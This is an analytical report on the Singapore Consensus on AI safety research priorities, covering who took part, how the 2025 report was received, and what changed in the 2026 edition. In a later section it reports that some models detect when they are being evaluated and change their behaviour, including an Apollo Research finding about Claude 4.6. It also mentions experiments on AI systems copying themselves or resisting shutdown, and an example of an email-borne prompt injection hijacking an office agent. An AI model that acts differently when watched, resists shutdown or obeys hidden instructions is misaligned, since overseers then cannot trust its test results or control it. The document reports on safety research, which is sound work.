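Her presence in Singapore widened the range of people who could comment on the draft, because without her the list would have included no Latin American institution. A written comment is no less useful when only one person sends it. For example, one reader could point out that a proposed test works only in English, and the coordinators could fix the passage in a sentence.

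Her participation may also have changed the report very little, since she was one of more than a hundred participants. Latin America and the Caribbean have about 8% of the world's population, so seats allocated by population would have given the region eight or nine. This is only a rough comparison, because the organisers were bringing together researchers, not representing populations. A bigger obstacle was their aim of recording broad agreement, because a topic raised by only one participant is unlikely to meet that standard.

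The published text fits the second reading somewhat better, since most of the subjects she stresses, apart from evaluation, get only a phrase or a sentence. But the text would look the same if she had never raised them. The consultation draft and her comments on it would help to decide between the two readings. If the remark about devices with limited resources was added at her request, her participation changed the text. The comments might also show that she proposed a passage on access to computing and could not get the coordinators to include it.

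Another Chilean expert might not have made the same comments. Rodrigo Durán, who runs Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, was on a panel with Sanchez-Pi in April 2025. In *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*, Ferraro (2026) reports his view that AI carries no risk in itself and that the threat comes from people who use it irresponsibly. This view is hard to reconcile with the concern in the Singapore text about loss of control, which could happen without any irresponsible user.

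Latin Americans have had other routes into international work on AI. Governments nominated the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, and the January 2025 edition lists nominees from Brazil, Chile and Mexico. The Singapore planners worked mainly from that report, so the region had some indirect influence on their sources before Sanchez-Pi saw the draft. At the United Nations, Loreto Bravo, director of a data science institute at a Chilean university, sat on the panel that wrote a preliminary report on AI for presentation in Geneva in July 2026. According to *Loreto Bravo, la experta en IA que expondrá ante la ONU* (Corvalán, 2026), she warned that regulation is advancing more slowly than the technology and that Chile faces large gaps in its ability to benefit from AI.

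## How the report was received and revised

Early press coverage of the 2025 report was friendly, but the praise came from people who had helped write the report. Euronews published an article by Davies on the day the report came out. Davies quoted only Tegmark and Lan Xue of Tsinghua University, both members of the committee that wrote the first draft. Xue saw the report as "a promising sign that the global community is coming together". Davies called Tegmark a contributor but introduced Xue as a dean who had attended the conference, so a reader could easily take Xue for an outsider.

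Tegmark appealed to governments' self-interest. He told Euronews that rival governments don't want "nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries", and he expected the same to hold for AI. He also went well beyond the report's technical agenda, hoping that governments would start treating AI like biotechnology before the next summit, in India. In biotechnology, each country has safety standards and a new drug must pass trials.

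The Singapore meeting dealt with a different question from the one in Paris, although the Euronews headline announced a global consensus despite the quarrel there. Governments in Paris decided whether to sign a political declaration, while individuals in Singapore, speaking for themselves, agreed on a list of research topics. An American researcher and a Chinese one can want the same experiment done even when their governments refuse to sign the same text. The meeting is therefore good evidence that these researchers agreed about research, but very weak evidence of the American or British government's position.

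The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* kept closer to the report's text. It reported that the drafters had deliberately left out political questions and that work on AI with guaranteed safety was still at an early stage. It did not include outside comment either.

The warmest assessment came from IMDA officials in Singapore, the host, who write in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that they are proud of the meeting and that the report brings "operational clarity" to the OECD's AI principles. The article is on the OECD's website, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own. The officials want research to take more account of regional needs, and they think Southeast Asian countries must also agree on governance issues that the priorities don't cover. Singapore had already run a challenge in which experts from several Asian countries tested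 AI models on regional languages and values.

Outside assessments of the report are few and short. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, none of whom is on the report's contributor list, count it among several "high-quality descriptive overviews" of the field. Published criticism is hard to find, perhaps because specialists broadly agreed with the report, or because few of them thought a list of research topics worth arguing with. Three objections are still fairly obvious, and readers can check each against the text.

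### Does agreement in the room show agreement in the field?

The organisers invited the participants, and many of them work for groups that exist to study or reduce AI risk, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Palisade Research. People who think the danger is exaggerated had less reason to attend.

A survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests what this selection could miss. Respondents fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, and they differed over how much safety research matters. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The Singapore report's passages on shutdown and corrigibility depend on much the same idea.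 Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The objection is therefore weak against the report's general premise but stronger against its more specialised topics, because experts who have never heard of an idea can't have made it a priority, even if they haven't rejected it.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) makes only modest claims for its definitions, but that doesn't address who took part. The promise to keep revising the text comes closer to doing so. Singapore's AI safety institute presents the report by Song and colleagues as "a living document" that is still open to views from researchers everywhere.

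Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub tried to collect such views at a workshop, which they announced in *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*. They wanted to hear what was missing from the report. Anyone could apply, subject to the hosts' approval, and applicants didn't need to know the report. 38 people signed up. But all three hosts had staff among the 2025 contributors, and the workshop was held in Singapore, so it widened participation only a little, mostly to people who were already nearby.

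### Priorities without a ranking

The 2025 report doesn't rank its topics, so a foundation can't learn from it which one to fund first. O'Brien and colleagues make this point about all the overviews they cite. Their survey shows what a ranking could add and why it is hard to produce.

A survey invited 515 researchers to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas from 1 to 5, and 53 rated at least one. The importance rating measured how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability rating measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

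Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow ranked first with a score of 21.25, its average importance rating of 5.00 multiplied by 4.25. Tests of whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour scored 20.19. But only three people had rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its average importance rating would have been 4.67 and its score about 19.8, putting it third. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough direction.

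Eight areas, including security engineering and research into how models reason internally, rated as highly important but not tractable, with tractability defined by what $10 million could achieve in two years. A government with more money and time might reasonably start with those areas.

So a ranking made in Singapore could have been quite arbitrary, and it would have been harder to agree on, since someone's preferred method would have come last. The objection still has force, because the report's title includes the word "priorities" and such a broad list gives little help in choosing.

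### A consensus that includes a disagreement

The 2025 report is called a consensus, yet it records experts' disagreement over how likely loss of control is. The drafters concluded that a sceptic and a worried researcher can still both want a test that would show which of them is right. The two would probably disagree about how much of a limited budget the test deserves, but the report doesn't deal with budgets.

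The passage is also a little lopsided because its only example of the range of opinion comes from one end, the well-known statement by AI executives and researchers that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The 2026 edition omits the passage about disagreement from its section on assessing loss of control. Its judgement is still that current systems lack the abilities needed, and it describes assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science. But it also reports "credible fears in the scientific community" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. By then there was more evidence, including experiments on whether AI systems can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The sceptics had not necessarily changed their minds, though, and someone who read only the newer section would not learn how divided experts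 had been.

### From New Delhi back to Singapore

The public call for an update came from Singapore, at a panel held during the India summit on 20 February 2026. The moderator, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe, named the Singapore report among the foundations for international work on AI safety and asked the speakers what to put first in the next year or two. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) has five different answers. Teo wanted to develop better testing tools and refresh the research priorities, because the field moves so fast that any such list is out of date as soon as it appears. No other minister on the panel asked for a new edition. The head of the OECD wanted progress on every front at once, Malaysia's digital minister wanted lasting institutions, a World Bank vice-president wanted more money for safety,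 and the investor Jaan Tallinn wanted AI companies to slow down.

At another session that day, Teo (2026) said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that she expected systems of interacting agents to feature prominently in the update. She also warned that other ministers in Southeast Asia would lose interest if the discussion felt too theoretical, and suggested starting with harmful AI-generated images and cybersecurity. All three subjects are prominent in the 2026 edition, though the year's incidents would probably have made them prominent anyway.

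The second meeting took place in May at a hotel on Sentosa, an island resort in Singapore. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, while the 2026 edition gives 18 to 19 May. Teo opened the "main conference" on the 18th, so the extra day was perhaps for preliminary events. IMDA cited the spread of AI agents and the growth of scams, cyberattacks and sexual images made with AI as reasons for the update. It also argued that countries should cooperate to make the most of limited research funds.

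Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said there had been offers to fund the research projects prioritised through the Consensus. She did not name any donor or amount. Funding would be the clearest sign that the Consensus changes what researchers do, since most of the evidence of its influence so far is that people mention it.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

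The new edition came out in July 2026.

| | 2025 report | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee in charge | 8 people | 14 people |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
| Metrology | A section of its own | No section of its own |
| Guide to priorities by policy area | None | Seven areas |
| AI agents | Main text only | Main text and a companion report |

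Societal resilience became a fourth area because, in the writers' view, the rise in incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, which includes watermarks and ways to trace AI agents, moved there from the control area. The material specifically on incident response and resilience grew from a single paragraph in 2025 to between one and two pages, and it covers practical measures such as patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

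Testing had become harder in the meantime because some models can now detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 4.6's output often mentioned that the model was being tested, and concluded that its test results were not reliable evidence that the model was aligned. Open-weight models had also come closer to the best closed ones, trailing them by an estimated 3 to 12 months depending on the ability. Several developers of closed models could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, so open-weight models with similar abilities may soon be available.

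The writers now acknowledge that open-weight models have particular benefits for research and customisation. They also respond in part to the complaint about ranking by singling out three needs as critical: dealing with misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. A separate guide lists the most urgent research for policy areas such as cyberattacks, child safety and mental health. The writers still do not rank these areas or estimate costs.

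The new edition acknowledges a limit on what any research agenda can achieve. Existing methods, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and monitoring, could probably have prevented some of the recent incidents, but companies didn't apply them well enough. The report concludes that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability, though research on AI policy remains outside its scope.

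The companion report goes furthest beyond the 2025 text, because it deals with what organisations should do now as well as what researchers should study. It sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents:

- In design, an agent should have only the access it needs ("least privilege"), an identity that others can trace, and records that an auditor can check.
- Before and during release, developers should validate the agent for its intended use, test it against attackers, and make sure that groups of agents remain stable.
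- In operation, people should be able to check the agent as it runs, interrupt it, understand what it is doing, and oversee it.

An office assistant that arranges meetings, for example, needs to see a calendar but not to make payments. If a fraudster hijacks it with instructions hidden in an email, least privilege limits the damage even when every other safeguard fails. Tools for some of these principles are already available, but the behaviour of many agents together is still an open research problem. Responsibility is split between the companies that build agents, those that use them, cloud providers and open-source developers.

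Governments have noticed the new edition, but there is little sign that they have used it. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* briefly describes it while covering the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026 for all 193 member states. Singapore has since made two proposals. In September, its foreign minister called for a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). A month later, its prime minister suggested an international trial of incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Shared incident reporting is one of the 2026 edition's recurring priorities, but other bodies, including the OECD, were already working on it, so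 the overlap doesn't show where the idea came from.

### Who took part in 2026

All eight members of the 2025 planning committee stayed on, and six people joined them. Four had already contributed in 2025: Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, Wan Sie Lee of IMDA, Brian Tse of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Lab were new contributors. The number of members based at Chinese organisations rose from two to five, but the committee still represents the same four countries: the United States, China, Singapore and Canada.

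The 2025 contributor list included staff of the main American AI developers but nobody from China's large technology companies. The 2026 list includes Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, which makes it easier to test the argument that competitors can share safety research. It also includes India's technology ministry, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the United Nations Development Programme.

No recognisably Latin American institution is listed for the later meeting, and there is no public explanation for Sanchez-Pi's absence. She may not have been invited, or may have been unable or unwilling to come. The number of countries grew, but the one institution from her region was no longer represented. Teo opened the meeting by asking the AI community to "broaden participation" and argued that smaller countries should not be passive consumers of technology from elsewhere. UNDP was working with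 IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the discussions with the Geneva dialogue, which gave absent countries at best an indirect way to contribute.

The revisions nevertheless moved the text slightly towards subjects that Sanchez-Pi had raised elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus now recognises the benefits of open weights and calls for safety benchmarks in many languages. It also calls for studies of AI's effects on society to include under-represented people, among them an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI. No evidence links these additions to her, and researchers in many countries had been making the same points.
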